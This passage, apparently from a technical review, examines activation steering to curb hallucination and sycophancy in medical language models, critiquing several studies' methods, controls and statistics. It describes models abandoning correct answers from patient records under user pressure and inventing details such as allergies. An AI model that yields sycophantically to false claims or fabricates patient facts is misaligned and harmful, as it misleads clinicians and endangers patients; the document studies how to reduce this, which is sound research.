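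To apply the edit, let *h* be the original activations, *z* their features and *z*′ the edited features. The autoencoder's decoder turns features back into activations, and the steered activations are

*h*′ = *h* + α[decode(*z*′) − decode(*z*)],

where α is the strength. This is called a residual update because it adds only the change caused by the edit. Suppose that one activation is 10, the autoencoder reproduces it as 9, and the edit lowers that to 7. Replacing the activation would give 7, but one point of the drop would be the autoencoder's own error. The residual update with α = 1 gives 8. In the radiology study, a method that blended in the replacement caused reports to deteriorate sharply once α reached 0.25.

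Steering improved a combination of four automatic scores by a relative 5.4%, 7.2% and 17.0% on the three models. But the error counts for the main model, RadVLM, on 3,314 test images are much less encouraging.

| Error | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| False finding | 5,305 | 6,417 |
| Missing finding | 7,888 | 7,234 |
| Wrong location | 1,040 | 1,208 |
| Wrong severity | 881 | 953 |
| All significant errors, including comparisons | 15,379 | 16,014 |

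Steering increased false findings, the errors that most resemble hallucinations about a patient's record, by 21%. The scores still improved because of how they treat omissions. The main score, GREEN, is the number of correct findings divided by the number of correct findings plus errors, and a missing finding counts as an error. For example, a report with three correct findings and five errors scores 3/8, or 0.375. If steering turns one missing finding into a correct one but adds two false findings, the report has four correct findings and six errors, and its score rises to 0.40.

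Nooralahzadeh and colleagues attribute the extra false findings to more complete reports and repeated stock phrases, and doubt that they are dangerous fabrications. They may be right, especially as total errors fell by 713 on a second dataset, but an automatic grader counted the errors. An assistant that reported more real allergies but also invented more would not be acceptable in a hospital.

The feature screening also has a weakness. In the last of the four layers, 494 of the 500 features were each followed by more false findings when switched off, but it is unlikely that almost all of them prevent false findings. The researchers compared every feature with the same 100 baseline reports, so if those reports happened to contain few false findings, every feature would look helpful. Alternatively, any disturbance to that layer might add false findings. Switching off random features would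 help distinguish useful features from these effects.

Feature steering is a reasonable choice for a team that wants to see what it is changing and has the compute for the setup, which took about 27 GPU-hours per model. For patient records, the team should select features by their effect on unsupported claims and count omissions separately. It would also need to repeat the selection for each model, because the effects of features that contributed to errors varied more across the three models than the effects of features that prevented errors.

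### Computing the direction

For each head *h* they keep, Tripathi and colleagues average its output over the faithful endings (ḡ) and over the unfaithful ones (ū). The steering direction is the difference between the averages, divided by its length:

*v* = (ḡ − ū) / ‖ḡ − ū‖

For example, suppose a head's output has only two numbers instead of 256, with ḡ = (0.5, 0.1) and ū = (0.2, 0.5). The difference is (0.3, −0.4), and dividing it by its length, 0.5, gives *v* = (0.6, −0.8). Contrastive activation addition uses the same average difference but usually leaves its length unchanged.

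The probe's weights are another possible direction, since they already separate the two kinds of ending, but a direction that works well for detection can work poorly for steering. Suppose one activation reflects the behaviour plus some noise, and another reflects only the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second from the first to cancel the noise. Steering along the probe's weights would therefore change the second activation, which has nothing to do with the behaviour, while steering along the difference between averages would not.

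*Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that steering along probe directions corrected no wrong answers in seven models, each tested at six strengths. The study shifted activations at only one layer and one position, and six of the seven models had no instruction training. Some models may not have learned the answers, and steering can't supply them. With patient records the answer is usually in the input, so this result doesn't rule out steering, but it is a good reason to start with the difference between averages rather than a probe direction.

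ContextFocus, the method by Anand and colleagues, compares prompts instead of endings. One prompt has an instruction to answer only from the supplied text (*s*), the text itself (*c*) and a question (*q*). The other has only the question. The direction is the average of

*a*(*s*, *c*, *q*) − *a*(*q*),

where *a* gives the activations at the last token of the prompt. The researchers averaged over 1,501 questions and used 20 wordings of the instruction, so that the direction would not depend on one phrase. They then compared several directions on Llama-3.1-8B, using passages that contradict well-known facts.

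| Direction built from | Gave the passage's answer | Gave the memorised answer |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 55.5% | 22.8% |
| Adding the instruction | 64.0% | 18.1% |
| Adding the passage | 67.0% | 11.4% |
| Multiple-choice pairs | 69.5% | 12.1% |
| Adding both (ContextFocus) | 75.4% | 8.0% |

On a different dataset, ContextFocus increased the share of simple questions that the model answered using the passage from 35.3% to 70.9%. The prompt described earlier did almost as well without steering (70.4%), and using both gave 77.5%. On harder questions with several altered facts, steering did much better than the prompt (53.3% against 30.0%), but adding the prompt to steering lowered the result to 48.6%. A developer should therefore test the combination before assuming that the two methods help each other.

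ContextFocus is appealing for patient records because it directly targets reliance on the supplied text, but its construction is hard to carry over. If a sensible model is asked what a patient is allergic to without being given her record, it says that it doesn't know. A direction built by comparing this response with the one it gives when it has the record might represent answering as opposed to declining. Steering with that direction could make the model more willing to answer when the record lacks the information. Building the direction from general-knowledge questions would avoid this problem, but developers would have to show that it transfers to patient notes.

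The steered answers were also half as long as the unsteered ones, averaging 15.6 tokens against 31.2. They were probably shorter partly because they no longer included statements that the passages were wrong, so steering may also remove useful warnings.

Both kinds of direction are fixed before the model receives a question. *MEDA*, a method for models that interpret medical images, instead retrieves imaging signs relevant to each question and uses them to guide the shift. It improved factuality by up to 10.2% on one X-ray dataset. A similar method for patient records might build each direction from the relevant note sections, but it would depend on finding them.

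### Keeping clinical content out of the direction

A direction can contain medical content as well as the unwanted behaviour. For example, X-ray reports use phrases such as "no interval change" to compare an image with an earlier one. More than 76% of the reports in a widely used training set mention earlier examinations, so models often make such comparisons even when they have seen only one image. But "unchanged" tends to occur with particular findings, so a direction that removes the word might also remove the findings.

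In *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two. Their method, SDLS, starts with pairs of reports on the same image, one with comparisons and one without. A language model sorts the findings into groups such as "improved", "worsened" and "unchanged". For each group, the researchers compute the main direction of difference between the paired reports. They make these directions perpendicular using QR decomposition, then average them.

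The average is meant to keep the habit of comparing, which every group shares, and cancel the medical content, which varies between groups. Averaging does this to some extent, but the perpendicular step works against it. Making each direction perpendicular to the earlier ones removes the part that overlaps with them, which includes some of the shared habit.

For example, suppose the group directions are (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.6), where the first number represents the habit of comparing and the other two represent medical content. Their plain average, scaled to length 1, has a habit component of 0.88. With the perpendicular step, that component is 0.83. The result also depends on which group comes first. The procedure doesn't identify the directions of medical content and remove them, which would be the more obvious way to protect that content.

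The reported results for BiomedGPT, the main model, are nevertheless good. A classifier's average score for unsupported comparisons fell from 0.237 to 0.189, and random or shuffled directions had no such effect. F1 for 14 clinical labels rose from 0.224 to 0.321, which suggests the reports became more accurate.

However, F1 also rose, to 0.295, in a version that inserted the direction as an extra input token, even though both measures of unsupported comparison stayed the same to four decimal places. If the reports barely changed, much of the apparent gain in accuracy must have some other cause.

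In one of the paper's examples, the steered report also loses clinical content. The reference report mentions pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs), and the unsteered model reported that it had progressed since an earlier image. The steered report omits both the comparison and the oedema.

SDLS did not reduce the classifier's score on a second, smaller model, and it had no effect on a third, LLaVA-Med. The researchers attribute the LLaVA-Med result to how that model handles images, but the unsteered model used almost no comparison phrases, so there was very little for steering to remove. A plain average over varied groups of pairs is a safer starting point for patient records, with the perpendicular step as an optional experiment.

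### Setting the strength

If the steering strength is too low, the answer doesn't change, and if it is too high, the text becomes incoherent. Anand and colleagues measured this on 1,000 questions by multiplying their steering direction by different amounts.

| Multiplier | Passage's answer | Memorised answer | Answers with marked repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.1% | 30.4% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 60.3% | 17.7% | 0.0% |
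| 2 | 70.8% | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 57.3% | 5.9% | 4.2% |
| 4 | 24.3% | 5.0% | 52.9% |

They chose a strength of 2. A developer who measured only the memorised answers would have chosen 4, because the number of them keeps falling even when the model can hardly answer at all. Any search for the best strength should therefore count correct answers as well as hallucinations. Li, Patel and colleagues similarly note that a model that always replies "I have no comment" never says anything false, so their main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones.

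Tripathi and colleagues look for the smallest steering strength that changes the model's behaviour while keeping its answers correct and readable. They try strengths such as 2, 4 and 6 and run four automatic checks.

| Check | Tool | Value in the paper's example |
|---|---|---|
| Did the answer change? | Similarity score using RoBERTa | 0.18 |
| Are medical answers still close to the references? | Similarity score using BiomedBERT | 0.74 |
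| Does the answer show the wanted behaviour? | Phi-3-mini for sycophancy, Mistral-7B for hallucination | 0.86 (Phi-3-mini) |
| Is the text fluent? | Perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text | 12.4 |

In the example, the chosen strength is 6 for both behaviours. Starting from the smallest strength is sensible because a larger shift is more likely to have side effects. But the paper gives no pass marks for the checks, and 20 validation pairs are too few for a precise estimate. If 17 of 20 answers showed the wanted behaviour, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 97%.

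The medical check doesn't test how the model answers questions about a patient's record, because it uses only 20 general questions from MedQuAD, a public collection. A similarity score may barely change if the model replaces "Percocet" with "naproxen", although the error could hurt Jane. A developer should add normal questions about real records, check each claim in the answers, and look for omissions.

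### Training the gate

Steering at a fixed strength affects every answer, including those that need no help. Tripathi and colleagues avoid this by training two small detectors on labelled user messages, one for false claims and one for pressure. Each detector scores the user's latest message from 0 to 1, and this score scales the corresponding shift.

| User's message | False-claim gate | Pressure gate |
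|---|---|---|
| Asks which service is listed | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Says it is Endocrinology and that "Medicine" was wrong | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| Says it is Endocrinology and demands agreement | 0.00 | 0.82 |
| Claims to have checked the record and demands confirmation | 0.91 | 0.88 |

The third message contains the same false claim as the second, but its false-claim gate is at zero. The two messages differ in whether they demand agreement, so the gates seem to respond more to a message's style than to whether its claim is false. This is hard to avoid if a detector receives only the latest message, because nobody can tell whether "the service is Endocrinology" is false without checking the record. The gate could therefore also open when a clinician correctly points out a mistake. Giving the detector the relevant part of the record, or activations from a point where the model has already processed it,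 might solve this.

On test messages, the false-claim gate had an AUROC of 0.807 for Gemma and 0.744 for MedGemma. The pressure gate had an AUROC of 0.841 for Gemma and 0.942 for MedGemma, so false claims were harder to detect than pressure in both models.

Two gates make sense only if each shift affects only its own behaviour. Tripathi and colleagues require the two directions to be nearly perpendicular, but this is weak evidence of independence because two random directions in 256 dimensions are usually nearly perpendicular too. Shifts to different heads can also interact in later layers. A better test is to switch on one shift at a time and see whether the other behaviour changes. MedGemma scored 79.31 on this test and Gemma only 50.00, on a scale from 0 to 100 where 100 means complete separation. The paper's headline scores of 86.96 for MedGemma and 77.30 for Gemma are higher because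 they average this result with three measures of internal structure.

A gate can also be all-or-nothing, steering at full strength whenever a risk score passes a threshold. This is easier to test because there are only two cases. A proportional gate makes a mild false alarm less harmful, but it steers too weakly when the detector is unsure about a claim that is false.

### Applying the shift

While the model writes, Tripathi and colleagues change the output of each chosen head at the newest token:

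*h̃* = *h* + α · *s* · ρ(*t*) · σ · *v*

The table defines the symbols. The strength and gate value come from the paper's examples, and the other numbers continue the two-number example above.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *h* | The head's output before steering | (0.3, 0.4) |
| α | Steering strength | 6 |
| *s* | Gate value | 0.78 |
| ρ(*t*) | Decay, which shrinks the shift after the first few tokens | 1 |
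| σ | How much the head's output normally varies | 0.5 |
| *v* | Steering direction | (0.6, −0.8) |
| *h̃* | The head's output after steering | To be calculated |

The size of the shift is 6 × 0.78 × 1 × 0.5 = 2.34. Multiplying this by the direction gives (1.404, −1.872), so the new output is

*h̃* = (0.3, 0.4) + (1.404, −1.872) = (1.704, −1.472).

The shift is half as large if the decay later falls to 0.5, and zero if the gate is at 0. Including σ gives a larger push to heads with naturally large variation, so the same strength can be used for every head.

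The shift in this example is almost five times the distance between the faithful and unfaithful averages, which was 0.5. With the same strength of 6 and gate value of 0.78, the shift would be at least 2.3 times that distance whatever the other invented numbers were. This is because the output moves by 4.68σ, while the averages can't be more than 2σ apart if σ is the standard deviation along the direction over equal numbers of faithful and unfaithful endings. The push may therefore take a head well outside its normal range. The model can tolerate this to some extent because other heads are unchanged, but the fluency check matters because that tolerance is limited.

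One way to limit the disturbance is to keep the activation's original length and change only its direction. SDLS does this in most of its experiments with the formula

*h̃* = ‖*h*‖ · norm(*h*/‖*h*‖ + λ*v*),

where norm scales a vector to length 1 and λ is the strength, which is negative when the aim is to suppress the behaviour that *v* represents. In the worked example, the head's output grows from a length of 0.5 to about 2.25. Scaling the result back to its original length would give about (0.38, −0.33). This protects later layers from unusually large inputs, but a strong push can still turn the activation in a direction that the model rarely produces.

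In Tripathi and colleagues' design, the shift decays, so it acts mostly on the start of the reply. That suits a question about a false claim, because once the model has written "The record does not support that", the rest of the reply is usually consistent with it. The design is less suitable for a long summary, where the shift would have faded before a hallucination in the fourth sentence.

The steering calculation adds very little work, but running the detectors can still slow the whole system. Tripathi and colleagues report that, compared with the unsteered models, Gemma took 1.03 times as long to run with steering and MedGemma took 1.85 times as long.

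### Neutral questions and spontaneous fabrication

When a clinician asks what Jane is allergic to, the message contains no false claim or pressure, so both gates should stay near 0 and the formula should leave the activations almost unchanged. If the unsteered model would have answered "Percocet and penicillin", the steered model will very probably do the same. Tripathi and colleagues explicitly require steering to leave the answer unchanged when both gates are at 0, which preserves invented allergies as well as correct answers.

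In tests, the false-claim gate opened on only about 4% of normal questions, so steering could prevent few spontaneous fabrications even if it worked perfectly whenever the gate opened. The design targets false-claim acceptance and sycophancy. A hospital whose main problem is invented facts would need a different gate.

Removing the gate is the simplest change. ContextFocus steers every answer at the same strength, so it also acts on neutral questions but risks changing answers that were already correct. Another option is to base the gate on the model's own uncertainty. *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a gate for image models that depends on token entropy at the previous step. The gate has to use the previous step because the current token's probabilities are available only after all the layers have run, which is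 too late to steer an earlier layer (*Right Token, Right Time*, 2026).

For Jane, such a gate might open after "Percocet" if the model is uncertain whether to stop or add another drug, but it would stay closed if the model were confident about penicillin. A probe that scores each token of the answer might catch some confident errors if the developer trains it on labelled answers about patient records.

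Besides changing the gate, the developer would need to build a new direction from the neutral pairs described earlier. The current direction comes from pairs in which the model accepts or rejects a claim, so it pushes the model towards replies such as "The record does not support that", which do not help when the clinician has asked an open question. To test whether the new gate helps, the developer could follow *Right Token, Right Time*, which keeps the direction, layer and strength the same and changes only the rule for when to steer.

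## Whether steering reduces hallucination

In the largest test on patient records, steering made two models much better at keeping a correct answer when the user insisted on a false one. Two other studies tried to correct medical errors by changing activations and mostly failed. The studies counted different errors and built their steering differently, so their results conflict less than they seem to. None tested whether steering stops a model from inventing a fact about a patient when asked a neutral question.

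### Keeping a correct answer under pressure

Tripathi and colleagues tested their steering on 200 discharge summaries that they had not used to build or tune it. The summaries are based on MIMIC-IV, a public hospital database whose notes have placeholders instead of personal details. They filled in the placeholders so that they could ask about these details.

In each test sequence, the model first answers a neutral question, such as which service Jane Doe's record lists. The user then tries four times to change the answer.

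| Level | Kind of pressure | What the user claims |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bare contradiction | The service is Endocrinology |
| 2 | Claimed verification | The user has rechecked the record, and it lists Endocrinology |
| 3 | Certainty | The user has checked several times and is completely certain |
| 4 | Authority | A doctor named in the record has verified Endocrinology |

Each summary had one sequence for hallucination, one for sycophancy and one for both together, for a total of 600 sequences per model. A language model, GPT-OSS-20B, graded the answers, and the researchers compared the levels at which the steered and unsteered versions first hallucinated or answered sycophantically.

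| Outcome | MedGemma-1.5-4B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Steered version held longer ("rescue") | 551 (91.8%) | 487 (81.2%) |
| Steered version gave in earlier ("harm") | 12 (2.0%) | 48 (8.0%) |
| No difference | 37 (6.2%) | 65 (10.8%) |

These differences are far too large to be due to chance, but "rescue" means only that the steered model resisted the pressure longer. If the unsteered model accepts Endocrinology at level 1 and the steered model accepts it at level 2, the sequence counts as a rescue, although both models end up wrong. A smaller test suggests that most rescued answers lasted through the final level of pressure. On ten records with five levels, steered MedGemma scored 0.9 or 1.0 at the last level and steered Gemma scored 0.8 or 0.9, while both unsteered models scored 0.

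The harm counts probably understate the risk of steering. If a model already gives in at level 1, steering can't make it give in any earlier, so that sequence can't count as harmed. In the smaller test, unsteered Gemma scored only 0.1 at level 1 for sycophancy, so harm was impossible in nearly all of those sequences. Unsteered MedGemma gave in at some point in 570 of the 600 main sequences, which left much more room for improvement than for harm.

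The sequences labelled "hallucination" test whether the model accepts false claims. The test records were new, but the paper doesn't state whether the wording of the pressure messages was also new. If the gates were trained on messages with phrases such as "I rechecked the verified record", they may have responded to those phrases in the test. A clinician who misremembers Jane's service is likely to use different words.

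Three reviewers with research experience in AI for healthcare compared pairs of answers without knowing which model or version had written them. Each reviewer saw 18 pairs, drawn from three records, three kinds of sequence and two models, and all three agreed on which answer to choose in every pair. Their mean confidence was 77.8% for sycophancy, 86.6% for hallucination and 85.6% for the combination. The paper implies, but does not state, that they always preferred the steered answer.

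This review is reassuring but very small. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers chose the three records, and it doesn't describe the reviewers as clinicians. The reviewers also picked the better of two answers instead of judging when a model had given in, so the review can't confirm the counts of 551 and 12. GPT-OSS-20B made the same 18 choices as the reviewers, but it gave its highest confidence score in 94.4% of cases, so its confidence scores are little help in finding doubtful grades.

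There is some independent evidence that steering can help a model resist pressure. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports results on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. Three steering methods raised the honesty score of Llama-3.3-70B from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%. The gains were largest for facts the model already knew and facts supplied in the prompt. The benchmark has no patient records, but pressing a model to contradict a fact in its prompt is quite similar to the example of Jane's potassium level.

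### Comparisons missing from the pressure test

The rescue counts show that the whole system works on these prompts, but not why it works. Tripathi and colleagues report no control that steers in a random direction, so some of the effect might come from disturbing the chosen heads, whatever the direction. A large enough disturbance could make the model less likely to begin with "You are right", even if its direction were unrelated to faithfulness to the record.

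A gated system needs to be compared with a control that uses the same gates but random directions. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) compares a fixed steering strength with one that varies with the context. Random directions rarely steered the models at a fixed strength, but they could steer effectively when the strength varied. A gated system's success may therefore depend more on when and how strongly it steers than on its direction. Tripathi and colleagues' gates only scale the steering between zero and full strength, so this result may not apply to their system, but the researchers could easily test it by keeping the heads, gates and strengths and replacing only the directions.

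The test would need more than one random direction as a control. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which covers steering the events in generated text, found that its random direction lowered the share of one type of event by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at another. The intended directions had much larger effects, so the main finding still held. With a weaker intervention, a single random direction could by chance hide a real effect or produce a false one.

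Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a review of 116 works, recommends two further controls for studies that claim to have found a meaningful direction: matched statements with the labels reversed, in case the direction represents a form of sentence, and paraphrases, in case it depends on particular words. In Jane's example, the reversed case would have a record that does list Endocrinology and a user who correctly points this out. Huang also describes a study that used true and false statements and pushed activations both ways. If Tripathi and colleagues' direction controls whether a model accepts false claims, subtracting it should make the model accept them sooner.

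The paper also doesn't compare gated steering with always-on steering, although it presents gating as an improvement. On the pressure questions, always-on steering might rescue as many sequences or more, because it would act on every false claim. The gates would then help only by leaving normal questions unsteered. Without the comparison, we can't tell how many rescues the gates prevent or how many correct answers they protect.

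For a hospital, the most important missing comparison is probably with a better prompt. To test the models without prompt engineering, the researchers told them only to be a helpful clinical assistant and to use the record to answer. They could have added a sentence telling the model to keep to the record when the user contradicts it. In the ContextFocus experiments described earlier, a prompt of this kind made Llama follow the passage on simple questions almost exactly as often as steering did. If one sentence made unsteered MedGemma give in to the user far less often, the benefit of steering would shrink.

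Finally, the paper does not test for spontaneous fabrication. Its neutral questions either established a correct answer before the pressure began or checked that steering did not change normal answers. It did not count how often each version of the model invented details such as a penicillin allergy.

No independent replication seems to have appeared yet. The paper links to a steering package for MedGemma on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, so another team could run many of these comparisons without rebuilding the system.

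### True-or-false medical questions

In *Do Clinical Question Answering Systems Really Need Specialised Medical Fine Tuning?*, Ray, Kashyap and colleagues (EACL 2026, industry track) report gains from steering on nine models. Their system, MedAssess-X, adds a vector to the activations in the second-to-last layer. The vector is the average difference between activations on correct and incorrect answers. A small classifier chooses one of three versions of the vector, depending on whether the question concerns triage, medical literature or advice for patients.

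The questions are true-or-false statements about general medical knowledge, such as whether the pancreas produces insulin. None involve patient records, although the paper presents this as a system for clinical question answering. There were 861 questions for training and 216 for testing. An error is therefore a wrong "True" or "False", and the model cannot invent a detail about a patient.

In the main results table, accuracy rose by three to five percentage points on every model. Gemma-3-27B went from 79% to 84%, a net gain of about 11 correct answers on 216 questions. The paper reports only the net change, but the strength of the evidence depends on how many answers changed each way. If steering corrected 11 answers and made none wrong, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. If it corrected 20 and made 9 wrong, a standard paired test would give a *p*-value of about 0.06. The gains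 on all nine models are encouraging, but the models answered the same questions, so these are not nine independent tests.

Unlike the pressure test, this study has a random control. Averaged over the models, accuracy was 78% without steering, 79% with random directions and 84% with the full system. This suggests that the direction matters, although the paper doesn't state how many random directions the researchers tried or whether these were the same size as the real one.

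However, the nine steered models in the main table have an average accuracy of 82%, which doesn't match the 84% in the control experiment. According to the text, steering adds 7–9% to the running time, but in the cost table every steered model runs faster than its unsteered version. The table's labels are probably swapped, since reversing them gives an increase of about the right size. The paper also mentions choosing the steering strength on a validation set but describes only a training and a test set. If the researchers chose the strength using the test questions, the reported gains are somewhat too high.

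The true-or-false format is also a problem because the researchers averaged activations over the words of the answer, so each pair compares "True" with "False". If more of the training answers were true than false, the vector would partly represent the word "True". On a test set with the same imbalance, steering the model towards that word could raise accuracy without improving its medical reasoning. The paper doesn't report the balance of answers. Even if the gain is real, it is weak evidence that a steered model would describe Jane's record more faithfully.

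### Neurons that predict wrong answers

Vankadaru and colleagues tried to correct wrong answers by changing the same activations that had predicted them in the detection experiments. They kept a fifth of the questions for testing and derived their interventions from the rest. They changed the neurons that contributed most to the layer's output, or shifted the activations along either their main direction of variation or the difference between the average activations for wrong and right answers. The controls were random neurons, unrelated directions and an intervention of zero strength.

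| Measure | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Change in output with selected neurons | 0.012 | 0.007 to 0.019 |
| Change in output with random neurons | 0.008 | 0.005 to 0.010 |
| Difference between the two | 0.0042 | −0.0002 to 0.0096 |

Steering the selected neurons was slightly more effective at changing the output, but the difference could be due to chance. Targeted steering also did not differ significantly from the controls in any of the 16 combinations of model and dataset after a correction for multiple comparisons.

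Lack of data explains only some of these null results. Llama-3.1-8B made only 89 errors on the automatically generated PubMedQA questions, so about 18 would be in the test set, and steering had very little to correct. But MedQA had more than 10,000 questions per model, which leaves about 2,000 for testing. If steering had corrected even a few percent of those answers without introducing new errors, the improvement should have been detectable.

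A more serious problem is that the interventions barely changed the output. Vankadaru and colleagues argue that this was not because the interventions were too weak, since increasing the strength did not make correct answers more likely. But the result would be the same if every strength they tested was too weak. A more convincing test would raise the strength until the text started to break down, as Anand and colleagues did for ContextFocus, and look for any improvement before that point.

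The paper's summary of effects also covers only the neurons. It gives no separate figures for the intervention using the difference between averages, even though that intervention is the closest to Tripathi and colleagues' method. The null result is good evidence against changing a set of predictive neurons in one layer, but much weaker evidence against steering in general. Vankadaru and colleagues leave open whether intervening on several layers, or on larger parts of the model, would work.

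Their result agrees with those of *Detection Without Correction* and Cavus and colleagues, described earlier. In all three studies, the model had to answer many of the questions from what it had learned in training, so steering may have failed because the model had never learned the answers.

### Missed hazards in triage

That explanation doesn't apply to *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026), because the information the model needed was in its input. The researchers gave models 400 patient messages or case descriptions and asked whether each contained a hazard that needed action, such as a dangerous drug interaction. Doctors had labelled 144 as hazardous and 256 as benign. The study compares four ways of changing a model's activations on the same cases, which makes it useful here even though a missed hazard is a failure of judgement rather than a hallucination.

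Concept steering used Steerling-8B, a model that passes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts whose values a user can set. The other methods used Qwen 2.5 7B. For feature steering, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder and raised the 20 features most associated with hazards. They also computed the average difference between activations on detected and missed hazards and added it at a single layer. They give this same calculation two names, "activation patching" at layer 22 and "truthfulness separator vector" at layer 23.

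| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost | Random control (corrected, lost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept steering | 17 of 85 (20%) | 25 of 47 (53%) | 26 of 85, 29 of 47 |
| Feature steering | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 of 79, 0 of 65 |
| Vector at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 (20%) | 5 of 65 (8%) | None reported |
| Vector at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 (6%) | 5 of 65 (8%) | 7 of 79, 7 of 65 |
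| Vector at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 (24%) | 4 of 65 (6%) | Not run |

Concept steering did more harm than good and worked no better than steering random concepts. Its best setting switched the hazard concepts off, which should make hazards harder for the model to notice. This suggests that the changes had little to do with hazards. The model's answers may also have varied between runs without steering, since the paper mentions non-random word choice only for the experiments that added a vector. Running the unsteered model twice would show how many answers change on their own.

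Feature steering changed no verdicts, even though 3,695 features differed significantly between hazardous and benign cases. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change. They could be right, but they rebuilt the layer's activations from the autoencoder's features, which usually disturbs the text, as it did in the radiology study described earlier. Since no condition had any effect, including the random one, a fault in the code could also have kept the change from reaching the model.

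The vector at layer 23 with a strength of 10 gave the best result, correcting 19 misses and losing 4 detections. The researchers did not run a random control at this strength because they ran out of allotted computing time. At a strength of 5, the vector had a net gain of 10 cases, while a random direction had a net loss of 6. The direction therefore seems to matter once the steering is strong enough, although one random direction is a limited comparison.

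There are reasons to doubt that this vector made the model better at triage. Basu and colleagues computed it from the same 144 hazardous cases that they used to test it, which tends to inflate the result. They also don't report how it affected the model's answers on the 256 benign cases. A vector that made the model recommend urgent care more often would correct missed hazards but also cause false alarms, and the table would show only the corrections.

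The third problem is the grading, which looked for phrases such as "call your doctor". The model often wrote phrases like "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which counted as misses. With a better list of phrases, Qwen's detection rate rose from 45% to 73%, so the model had probably detected about half of the 79 hazards counted as missed. Some of the 19 corrections may be only changes of wording, and the vector may partly represent the difference between two wordings of the same advice.

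Basu and colleagues conclude that models have near-perfect internal knowledge of hazards but fail to act on it, because a probe separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUROC of 0.982. Much of that score could come from differences in who wrote the cases. Doctors wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases but only 68 of the benign ones, and the rest were real patient messages. A detector that only recognised doctor-written cases would have an AUROC of about 0.83. The probe scores higher, so it detects something more than authorship, but the gap between what the model represents and what it does is smaller than Basu and colleagues conclude.

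### Why the results disagree

The table compares the four studies on the points most likely to explain their results.

| Study | Error | Answer in the input? | Examples compared to build the steering | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tripathi and colleagues | Accepting a false claim | Yes | Two replies to the same question | Large gain |
| Ray and colleagues | Wrong true-or-false answer | No | Two answers to the same question | Gain of 3–5 points |
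| Vankadaru and colleagues | Wrong exam or research answer | Not for exam questions | Right and wrong answers to different questions | No reliable gain |
| Basu and colleagues | Missed hazard | Yes | Detected and missed hazards in different cases | Mixed, with a gain at high strength |

The most important difference is probably the type of error, although both types are called hallucination. In the pressure test, the model has Jane's record and has normally just given the right answer, so steering only has to stop it from abandoning that answer. In an exam question, steering has to make the model find an answer it may not know. But this explanation is incomplete, because MedAssess-X reports gains on questions with no source text, and triage proved difficult even though the case was in the input.

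The way the steering vector is built could explain all four results. If researchers build it by comparing correct answers to some questions with wrong answers to others, the vector also reflects whatever makes a question hard, such as its subject or length. Adding that vector to the activations may do nothing useful. ContextFocus also compared prompts with the same question and had a large effect. But nobody has changed only this part of the design, so the pattern could be a coincidence.

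General research on steering suggests why pairs about false claims might work particularly well. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested steering on 36 sets of questions about a model's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the differences within the training pairs pointed in similar directions, and when the two kinds of example were well separated along the average direction. Even where steering helped on average, it could have no effect or the opposite effect on individual questions.

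Pairs about false claims probably meet Braun's conditions, since nearly every faithful ending rejects the claim and every unfaithful one accepts it. Wrong medical answers have much less in common. A model may confuse two drugs in one question and misread a blood test in the next, and there may be no single direction that corrects both. *FineSteer* (2026) supports this explanation. Methods that made a new vector for each question reduced hallucination significantly more than methods that used one vector for all questions, and the gap was wider than it was for blocking harmful requests.

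A developer can check Braun's conditions before running a full test by subtracting the unfaithful activations from the faithful ones in each pair and measuring how closely each difference aligns with the average difference. If pairs about invented allergies align much less closely than pairs about false claims, a single steering direction is unlikely to work well for both.

Steering strength also matters more than the researchers who reported null results acknowledge. Tripathi and colleagues raised the strength until the model's behaviour changed, and Basu and colleagues found a net gain only at strengths of 5 and 10. Vankadaru and colleagues' interventions hardly changed the model's behaviour. Until someone repeats their experiment with interventions strong enough to change many answers, it will be unclear whether they targeted the wrong neurons or steered too weakly.

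The choice between heads and neurons is a less convincing explanation. The evidence for steering individual neurons is poor, but ContextFocus succeeded by steering all the activations at one layer, without singling out heads. Its success also counts against Basu and colleagues' suggestion that single-layer changes generally fail because later layers undo them.

The choice of layer may still matter. Vankadaru and colleagues intervened mainly where their probes detected errors best, which may not be where steering has the most effect. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), a study of whether models' reasoning mentions the hints they use, acknowledges that this is a weak way to choose a layer, because its probes had memorised their training data. Steering in that study worked reliably only on the largest of three models, Gemma-3 12B. The share of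 answers that mentioned the hint rose by 0.26 on one set of questions but by only 0.10 and 0.07 on two others. Results from one model and dataset are therefore a poor guide to results on others.

Small samples explain the least of the disagreement between these studies. They make some of Vankadaru and colleagues' 16 comparisons uninformative and leave the size of Basu and colleagues' best result uncertain. But chance could not plausibly turn an effect as large as 551 rescues against 12 harms into the flat results on thousands of exam questions.

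An experiment on one model and one set of records could separate most of these explanations. Researchers would build one direction from false-claim pairs and another from neutral questions where the model sometimes invents a fact. They would test each direction on both kinds of question, increasing the strength until the text becomes incoherent, and compare the results with those from random directions and from a prompt instructing the model to keep to the record. If the false-claim direction also reduced invented facts on neutral questions, Tripathi and colleagues' result would be relevant well beyond disagreements between a clinician and a model.

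## Whether steering leaves correct answers intact

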